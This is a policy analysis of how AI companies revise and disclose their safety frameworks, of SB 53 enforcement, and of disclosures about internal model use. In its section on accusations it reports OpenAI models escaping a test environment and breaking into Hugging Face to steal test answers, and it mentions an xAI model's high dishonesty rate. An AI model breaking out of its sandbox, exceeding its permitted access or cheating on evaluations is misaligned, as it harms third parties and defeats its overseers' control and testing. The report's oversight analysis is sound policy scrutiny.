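| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
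| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Longer explanations were not much more complete. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet on the strict measure two-thirds of the changes were silent. Anthropic had accurately introduced it as a discussion of "some of the thinking behind the changes". Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 in 358 words and had the lowest rate of silent changes. It issued no press release, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but it included a list of changes at the back of the framework.

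Companies may leave out less when they break an explanation into more items. The rank correlation between the number of items and the strict rate was −0.58, where −1 would mean that every explanation with more items left out a smaller share. Eight revisions are too few to establish this, and there are clear exceptions. Microsoft published six items, as Google DeepMind did for version 3.1, and had the highest rate. Lists left out slightly less than prose (61 per cent against 70), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

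Some of the omissions look important. None of the twelve numbered items in OpenAI's April 2025 list of changes mentioned a footnote saying that models derived from one below the "High" threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not mention that the company had dropped a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

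Even the strict measure counts some changes as announced when the company described them only in general terms. Version 3.0 dropped a promise to delete model weights in certain circumstances. Anthropic's post did not mention this promise, but Zhu counted its removal as announced because the post explained that Anthropic was giving up hard unilateral commitments in general.

On the other hand, counting individual commitments makes companies look more secretive than counting larger units would. If a company rewrites five related sentences and describes one of the changes clearly, Zhu's main measure can record four silent changes. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

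### Most revised commitments became weaker

Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these, or 75 per cent. More than four in ten of the 536 commitments in the older versions therefore ended up weaker or no longer in the framework.

This count exaggerates how far companies retreated, partly because Zhu coded a commitment as weakened whenever a company strengthened one part of it and weakened another. Leaving out the 54 such cases reduces the share to 70 per cent.

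The larger problem is that the 75 per cent excludes the 173 new commitments. If each of these counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated only 11. Companies were adding commitments while loosening old ones, which may be why the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described the frameworks of the five leading American companies as "fuller" but complained that they had "weak teeth".

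Readers also can't tell from the numbers whether the additions made up for the losses, because the count gives Anthropic's pause commitment the same weight as a promise to hold a meeting.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54). The same pattern held in seven of the eight revisions, although several of these included only a few strengthenings. The gap was widest at Google DeepMind. In explaining versions 3.0 and 3.1, the company clearly identified 11 of the 17 strengthenings that Zhu found, but none of the 23 weakenings.

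On the lenient measure the difference almost disappears, with companies silent about 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings. They mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. "Sharpened" is one example of this unclear wording. Another is "adjusting", which Microsoft used when it went from a review every six months to one every twelve.

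Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. One is that staff who write a changelog describe the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest, but this would not explain why they missed weakenings in particular. The other, which fits the results better, is that companies describe what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu does not infer that anyone intended to hide anything, since the staff may simply be enthusiastic about their new safeguards.

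### Before and after SB 53 took effect

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after 1 January 2026. The strict rate was 60 per cent (92 of 153 changes) for the three earlier revisions and 67 per cent (160 of 239) for the five later ones. The data do not support the conclusion that companies became less open once the law applied to them.

OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and they moved in opposite directions.

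| Company | Before 2026 | From 2026 | Change in strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% (44 of 79) | 67% (58 of 86) | +12 points |
| Google DeepMind | 75% (24 of 32) | 48% (13 of 27) | −27 points |
| Both, counting every change equally | 61% (68 of 111) | 63% (71 of 113) | +2 points |
| Both, counting each company equally | 65% | 58% | −8 points |

The share of changes that these two companies didn't mention either rose slightly or fell, depending on whether Anthropic's much longer lists of changes get more weight. Most of the overall rise comes from the companies that joined the comparison in 2026, which together left 71 per cent of their changes unmentioned. Without earlier revisions from those companies, we can't tell whether they had become less open or had always left out this much.

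Chance could also explain the gap. Even if all 392 changes were independent, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in six. The same staff presumably explained all the changes in a given revision, so the changes are not independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

The comparison also depends on which revisions it includes. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy of the policy with every insertion and deletion marked, for five of its revisions. Zhu treated these as fully disclosed and left them out, although four of the five date from 2026. If each of the four contained five material changes, as the one Zhu traced did, including them would reduce the later rate from 67 to 62 per cent. Zhu also didn't trace two revisions from early 2025, one by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind, which would have increased the earlier group from three revisions to five.

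A bigger difficulty is that SB 53's duty to justify changes probably applied to only three of the five later revisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary policy, not the framework it uses to comply with the act, and Naver's models probably fall below the act's computing threshold. The other three revisions, by Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, include both the lowest and the highest rates in the study.

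The compliance framework that Anthropic does use for SB 53 provides more direct evidence, although Zhu did not code its revisions. According to its changelog, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories on 2 March 2026 "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This gives a reason, which is what the act asks for, but it doesn't show whether the thresholds went up or down. Readers cannot check, because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier text. Later entries are a little more helpful. In June and July, Anthropic said that some of the changes matched those in its voluntary policy, where readers can consult a redline.

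The comparison rules out the possibility that SB 53 led companies to start identifying every material change, because the strict rate would then have fallen close to zero, and it did not. The figures are consistent with a smaller improvement, a smaller decline or no effect. Zhu also says that so few revisions cannot support a causal claim.

### Revisions with no explanation

xAI has revised its framework four times, and Zhu found no changelog, post or other statement about any of the revisions. They contained 88 material changes, half of them in the revision of 30 June 2026. In that revision, xAI weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10. One of the weakened commitments was its numerical limit on dishonesty.

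The silent revision rate leaves out xAI, which explained none of its changes, so it makes the industry look better than it is. Counting all of xAI's changes as silent raises the overall strict rate from 64 to 71 per cent. It also narrows the gap between the periods, with rates of 69 per cent before 2026 and 72 per cent afterwards.

By June 2026, SB 53 required covered companies to justify material modifications, but the study cannot establish whether xAI's silence broke the law. Zhu may have missed a justification that xAI published somewhere unusual or later took down. Zhu also judges whether each commitment changed materially, while the act applies the term "material," which it does not define, to the framework as a whole. Still, a revision with 44 changes that Zhu judged material is a good reason for the Attorney General to ask xAI for its justification.

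Companies have sometimes changed a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label, mostly to correct typos or links. The exception was Meta. In March 2025, it replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text, also labeled 1.1, that no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most capable existing ones.

### How reliable the figures are

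Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to code all 710 records, then personally reviewed the difficult ones. Further runs of Claude recoded the records as a check, but no other person coded them independently. Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the results and settled the disagreements, so a bias in the rules could have affected every stage. Using Anthropic's model is also awkward because Anthropic has published more versions than any other company in the study. There is no sign that this helped Anthropic, but a human coder would have been a better check than another Claude model.

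The models agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it weakened the framework, but less well on whether the company had announced it. Two other versions of Claude had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6 against Zhu's final codes for whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance, and researchers often regard anything below 0.667 as too low even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about where partial announcement begins.

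When Zhu re-examined the disputed records, the lenient rate dropped from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate barely moved, from 67 to 64 per cent. The 30 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on how much credit a vague mention deserves. The evidence is stronger that companies fail to identify most changes clearly and that most revised commitments became weaker. Using a different method, Stelling, Murray and colleagues also report in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that some commitments seem to have weakened over time without clear justification.

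Nobody has applied the same measure to other industries, so we can't tell whether 64 per cent is unusually high. Banks and drug companies might do no better when they revise their internal policies. A change in a published framework also doesn't necessarily mean a change in practice. A company could delete a promise to run tests and still run them, or keep the promise and run them badly.

### Should companies have to list every change?

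Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. This should take little work, since a company already has both versions and its staff presumably know what they meant to change.

Anthropic lists five changes in the changelog for version 3.4 of its policy. It explains, with reasons, that fully unredacted Risk Reports must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, so a reader can tell immediately that fewer people may see them. Anthropic promises in the same policy to record the differences between versions in this changelog, but its entry for version 3.0, by far the largest revision, consists of two sentences and a link to the announcement.

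A redline can show changes that a company's written list leaves out. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's version 3.1, which made five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline showed all five. Based on Anthropic's written explanations alone, two of the five were silent on the strict measure, and the explanations did not mention one of those two at all.

Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty. That seems too generous, partly because the duty is supposed to require companies to state the direction of a change, and a redline doesn't do that. A company could also technically comply with a redline that buries important edits among corrections to commas, a risk Zhu acknowledges. The risk was manageable in version 3.1, where the redline had only 15 marked passages. In a complete rewrite, almost the whole document would be marked, so redlines are least useful for the revisions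 that readers most need to understand. This probably helps explain why Anthropic offers redlines for every revision since May 2025 except version 3.0.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A redline of that rewrite might be nearly unreadable. A table that set each old commitment beside its replacement, or a blank if there is none, would be much more useful.

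A list has the opposite weakness, because the company decides what goes on it. When Anthropic released version 3.1, it described two updates and some smaller edits for style and clarity. It didn't think either update significantly changed the policy's substance, but Zhu coded four commitments as weaker than before. This may be an honest disagreement, but such disagreements would keep arising under a law that required companies to list "material" changes without defining the term.

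Requiring both a list and a redline would deal with much of this. Readers would start with the list, and a sceptical researcher could use the redline to check for omissions. A company that presented its list as complete but left out a weakened safeguard would also run some legal risk under SB 53, because it might be misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Companies would also have to keep old versions available. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists all four versions of its framework. On its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page, Anthropic keeps the original wording of goals that it has completed or meaningfully modified. It could do the same for its compliance framework.

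Regulators could make some progress without a new statute. New York's new office will be able to add publication requirements by rule, and the EU's AI Office already receives every updated framework from signatories of the Code, so it could compare the versions. California would probably have to amend SB 53. OpenAI has already asked the state to extend the act to models still in training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), so legislators may reopen it anyway.

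The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 would also benefit if companies said what they changed. An auditor who checks a company's conduct only against its current framework will treat every commitment the company has weakened without saying so as the normal standard.

The most serious objection to requiring companies to list their changes is that, like the penalties for breaking a framework, it would give them a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises only "appropriate" testing could test half as often without changing its framework's text, so it would have nothing to list. The requirement would work better alongside a rule on how specific a framework must be, which SB 53 does not have.

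## What happens when a company is accused of breaking its published framework?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the act took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. By early December, the California Attorney General had not announced a finding on the allegation or any penalty under SB 53. By then, OpenAI had named a different document as its framework under the act, one that does not contain the disputed requirement.

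### The rule and the rating

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks by itself. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity for the first time. A High model removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, which cover competition puzzles, flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI could not rule out a High capability, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

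A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows what follows from each rating. For a High cyber rating, the safeguards column lists security controls, protections against misuse by outsiders, and safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. The entry contains no other condition.

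OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only by reviewing what the models had already done. It conceded in the system card that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which its staff assess whether safeguards are sufficient. In a note, it then called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a task such as a cyberattack over many steps without human direction.

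The Midas Project did not accept this, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

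Outsiders could accuse OpenAI only because it had published its rule, its rating, and a frank account of its monitoring. If OpenAI had rated the model just below High, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare.

### Which reading fits the framework better?

The phrase "in conjunction with", which OpenAI used in the system card, was already in the same row of the table, in the column that describes the risks. There, OpenAI warns that models with long-range autonomy that could get around its technical controls might undermine its ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader could reasonably conclude that the misalignment safeguards address this risk and are unnecessary without it.

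However, the rule's wording supports the Midas Project. OpenAI attached conditions such as "for external deployment" to other safeguards in the same column, but did not mention autonomy there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the framework came out in April 2025, gave a slightly less certain reading. It listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as "probably" a consequence of a High cyber rating.

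A second table in the framework says, in its entry on long-range autonomy, that a model with High capabilities in any tracked category requires a "misalignment" safeguards report. Read literally, this covers every High model, autonomous or not. But the table lists the requirement as a response to autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to autonomous models. OpenAI had treated earlier models as High for biology, so on the literal reading it would have owed such reports for months before anyone complained.

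Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence was thin. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete command-line tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. These findings make the lack of robust tests more important, although completing long software tasks is not the same as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack.

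OpenAI also treated uncertainty about hacking differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It rated the model High because it could not rule out dangerous hacking skills, but it left out the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. Under an appendix to its framework, OpenAI can meet the misalignment standard by establishing that a model lacks autonomous capability. The suggested evidence is an evaluation showing that the model *cannot* act autonomously in the relevant way, which is a much stronger finding than having no evidence that it can.

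The Midas Project therefore has the better case on the framework's wording, and a reasonable one even on OpenAI's interpretation. It might still lose in court, because the framework leaves a lot to "holistic judgment" and the appendix describes its safeguards as illustrative. Four months before the dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the document did not guarantee any particular safety practice. If they were right, it would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke the framework.

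If OpenAI did break its framework, an honest misreading would not excuse it, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements.

### What the Attorney General has done

In February, a representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI investigation was about sexualised images, not catastrophic risk.

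California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office took its first known formal steps against OpenAI over a different event. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a hacking test. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena and described a formal investigation of the incident and broader monitoring of AI companies' compliance with California law. The same day, *Rob Bonta: We're Looking Very Closely at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the Attorney General was watching both companies.

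California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on Monday 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, its law on frontier models. The state's first big lawsuit over the safety of a frontier model does not rest on SB 53's penalty clause, though the state might still be able to use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim.

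The Hugging Face attack is relevant to the February dispute because the missing safeguards were meant to protect against a model acting on its own inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The models involved were later and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards. But it shows that the risk was real and that OpenAI's monitoring still could not stop it in time five months later.

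### The accusations since February

The attack prompted two further accusations. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who argued that the models had now clearly shown long-range autonomy. "So where are the safeguards now," he asked. OpenAI would find it much harder to use its February defence for a model that had worked independently for days.

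Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached that level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston acknowledged that the company had some grounds to disagree, because one definition of Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. But under an alternative definition, a model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met either definition, and instead promised a technical report.

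In February, Nolan described the commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding. OpenAI then made its Frontier Governance Framework the binding document, and in July Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. So even if OpenAI should have halted development in July, it may have broken only a voluntary promise.

Other companies have faced accusations, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several that the Midas Project has tracked. The one that most clearly falls under SB 53 concerns Google. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini that scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

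A Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, Google may have deployed a new frontier model seven days before publishing its report. But outsiders can't check which model Deep Think was using. The OpenAI dispute was unusual because so many of the relevant facts were public.

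Gallagher gives a simpler, older example, from before SB 53 was in force. In August 2025, xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, a week after setting a limit of 50 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model.

### Write more clearly, promise less or rate models lower?

In response to the February dispute, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. It announced a rewrite in August but had apparently not published a new version by November. The clarification therefore existed only as a note in one model's system card, where someone reading the framework would not find it. There is no public evidence that any other company has reworded its framework because of the case.

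There is more evidence that OpenAI now promises less in the document that binds it. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes the second of three cyber tiers in nearly the same words as the old High level, but does not attach misalignment safeguards to it, saying only that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations". OpenAI also says it runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with restricted outside access by default. A model could break out of its sandbox without contradicting either statement.

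This fits the idea that the February accusation taught OpenAI's lawyers to avoid precise commitments, but nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI also had to satisfy European rules, and Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework before the dispute began. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that OpenAI's document appeared the day after the Illinois House passed its audit requirement, which may be a coincidence. OpenAI has kept the disputed rule in its voluntary policy and says the two documents together describe its practices.

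The most damaging lesson companies could draw from the accusation is to rate their models lower. OpenAI attracted it by rating GPT-5.3-Codex High without being certain the model deserved it, and a more self-interested company might have waited for definitive evidence. OpenAI's later ratings don't suggest that it drew this lesson, since it rated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity. In August it said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

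Astra is a weak test because OpenAI could hardly have played down a model's hacking skills a month after the Hugging Face attack. Borderline cases matter more, but outsiders can't see them, because a company that rationalizes a lower rating publishes a system card with nothing obviously wrong in it.

Companies may also have learned that an accusation does them little harm, at least at first. OpenAI received some bad publicity in February, but it kept selling the model and has faced no known penalty under SB 53 for releasing it.

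### "Trust but verify"

Before any of this happened, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California's act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". It predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so the state might act only in egregious cases. ARI still called the act a good first step, but it objected to making SB 53 the model for a national law, which would be much harder to amend.

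The February dispute largely matches the prediction. A small watchdog group read the system card, a magazine reported the group's complaint, and OpenAI judged its own compliance. No independent body had to rule on OpenAI's compliance before or after the release.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning could have assessed whether the evidence showed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It would have had more trouble with the rule's wording, since OpenAI wrote it and could say what it had meant. Calvin told Mission Local that if California had enacted SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, the state could already have started work on mandatory audits. But audits take time to set up, and it is far from certain that a new auditor would have been ready to examine this release.

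Gallagher makes a stronger objection to relying on audits. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the document is easy to comply with. She prefers the arrangement in American accounting, in which an expert non-profit board, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the standards that companies must meet.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball believes AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that people who understand the technology should lead. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write technical standards, but does not think this means the companies should write them.

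The fullest defence of California's approach comes from Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who call it "trust but verify". They argue that legislators may lock in bad policies if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence, which the government can use to check their claims and write better laws. On this view, the February dispute was a partial success because it exposed an unclear rule and a missing test for autonomy before either had contributed to a known disaster.

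But the state has not yet done much of the verifying, at least in public. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. After doing this work, several contributors moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome: one writer to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives SB 53 reports, and Ball, who advised on the report, to OpenAI.

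In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed federal rules that differ in how much power they give an outside checker. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, while the government could block or reverse one under Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator who agreed with the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex could have said so but could not have stopped the launch.

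### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. In a letter to Newsom at the time, it warned about the cost of state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

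Darren Kimura, the chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller ones would have to pay for extra staff, technology and internal reviews. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

SB 53's main duties already exempt smaller companies, so the proposal would hurt start-ups only if California also lowered the revenue threshold or applied the new duties more widely. At first, it would most likely affect OpenAI's large rivals. OpenAI said its new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal requirement would make competitors bear similar costs. OpenAI therefore has a commercial motive even if no start-up is affected, though the requirement would also make it harder for OpenAI to drop the safeguards later.

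The proposal would come close to giving the Midas Project what it wanted in February, since developers would have to monitor their own models for dangerous behaviour before release. Because the duty would be in a statute, a company could not remove it by publishing a new framework. But monitoring by the developer is not independent verification. Unless California also gave an outside party access to the results, the public would again depend on the developer to report what it had found.

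## What do companies tell governments but not the public?

Under SB 53, covered companies report critical safety incidents and the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models to California, but they don't have to disclose either to the public. A company can therefore comply with the act without publishing a risk assessment of its most capable model, as long as it never releases that model. Companies may also redact parts of the documents they publish. Most of what the public learned in 2026 about internal models and incidents came from documents that companies published voluntarily, especially Anthropic's Risk Reports.

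### What California receives in confidence

Companies file both kinds of report through a secure portal, described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). For reports on internal use, the page quotes the statute and gives no template. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. A company could send a detailed account of how it monitors its models, or a paragraph concluding that the risk is low.

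The act does not define "internal use" either. The legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025) suggested it might refer to updates or modifications to a model. Charnock and colleagues are more concerned with models that do AI research, generate training data or help evaluate other models. Summaries based on these two readings would have little in common.

Only officials see the summaries. The act does not require the state to publish anything about them, so a company could file four a year indefinitely without the public learning what they contain.

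The incident reports are more specific. According to Inside Global Tech, each must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the state may accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. Some of this information may therefore eventually go to the federal government instead.

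The public should get its first glimpse of these reports in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services begins sending the governor and legislature a yearly anonymised summary. So few companies are covered that the office may have to omit most details to keep them anonymous.

The first summary could also list no incidents, even though companies described dozens of failures in 2026. The Hugging Face attack, for example, hurt nobody, so it probably doesn't count as a loss of control under the act.

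### Models that stay inside the company

If a company begins using a new model internally in January and releases it in June, the state should receive a summary of any risk assessment by about April, about two months before the public gets a system card.

Such delays are routine. In its first *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Claude Opus 4.6 inside the company before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. Staff used it for research, model training and security, and in some settings it ran without a human operator.

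The delay could become permanent for the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, reported that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some questioned whether to train new ones at all. More than two dozen sources described the debates and said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely.

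The employees were worried about safety, and nothing in the article suggests that anyone wanted to avoid publishing a system card. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

If both companies kept their strongest models internal, for whatever reason, the system cards that SB 53 requires would describe only their weaker ones.

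The public can see what unreleased models produce without seeing any report on their risks. Mills says that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate hundreds of mathematical proofs. Publishing a proof does not make the model available to anyone, so it does not count as deployment.

Some people hope that companies will keep frontier models in-house but sell products for business and science that use them. Whether such a product requires a public report might depend on whether customers use the model itself or only receive its results.

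### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has gone further than SB 53 requires. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that it has such a model and has not published an analysis of comparable risks, it must publish one within 30 days.

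The policy leaves Anthropic some discretion. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so a slow assessment delays publication. An internal model that was more dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would not trigger the promise. Each report also describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication.

When the policy appeared, Williams and Freund wrote that the information in Risk Reports looked broadly consistent with what companies must send California confidentially. The reports and the confidential submissions still differ in several ways.

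| | Summary of internal use under SB 53 | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Required | Voluntary |
| Frequency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three to six months, with some updates in between |
| Risks | Catastrophic risk as the act defines it, including some cyberattacks | Misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons |
| Contents | Not specified | Test results, safeguards, level of risk, and whether the benefits justify it |
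| Readers | State officials | Anyone, with redactions |
| Outside review | None required | Required in narrow circumstances |

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), shows how much a company can publish on these subjects. Anthropic supports its case on misalignment with eight separate claims, lists the weaknesses of that case, and describes in an appendix how it monitors its staff's use of its models. It also discusses an unreleased model it calls Model 2.

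According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 was somewhat more capable than the earlier Claude Mythos 5 but had not been through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it trains but does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). SB 53 did not require Anthropic to tell the public that Model 2 existed.

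The Next Web considered another disclosure more serious. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and a software setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs. Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the transcripts, and its staff read the most worrying ones that did not come from planned safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic said the discovery of the missing filters made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

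The contractor problem also made Anthropic's February report wrong. Anthropic had rated the risk of its models helping people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. In August it revised that rating to low. A system card describes a model at the time of release, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly require a company to correct one later. A recurring report gives Anthropic a regular occasion to correct earlier mistakes.

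In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading the 186 pages published in August. He found a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic "did not have to disclose". His overall view was moderately positive, provided that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst.

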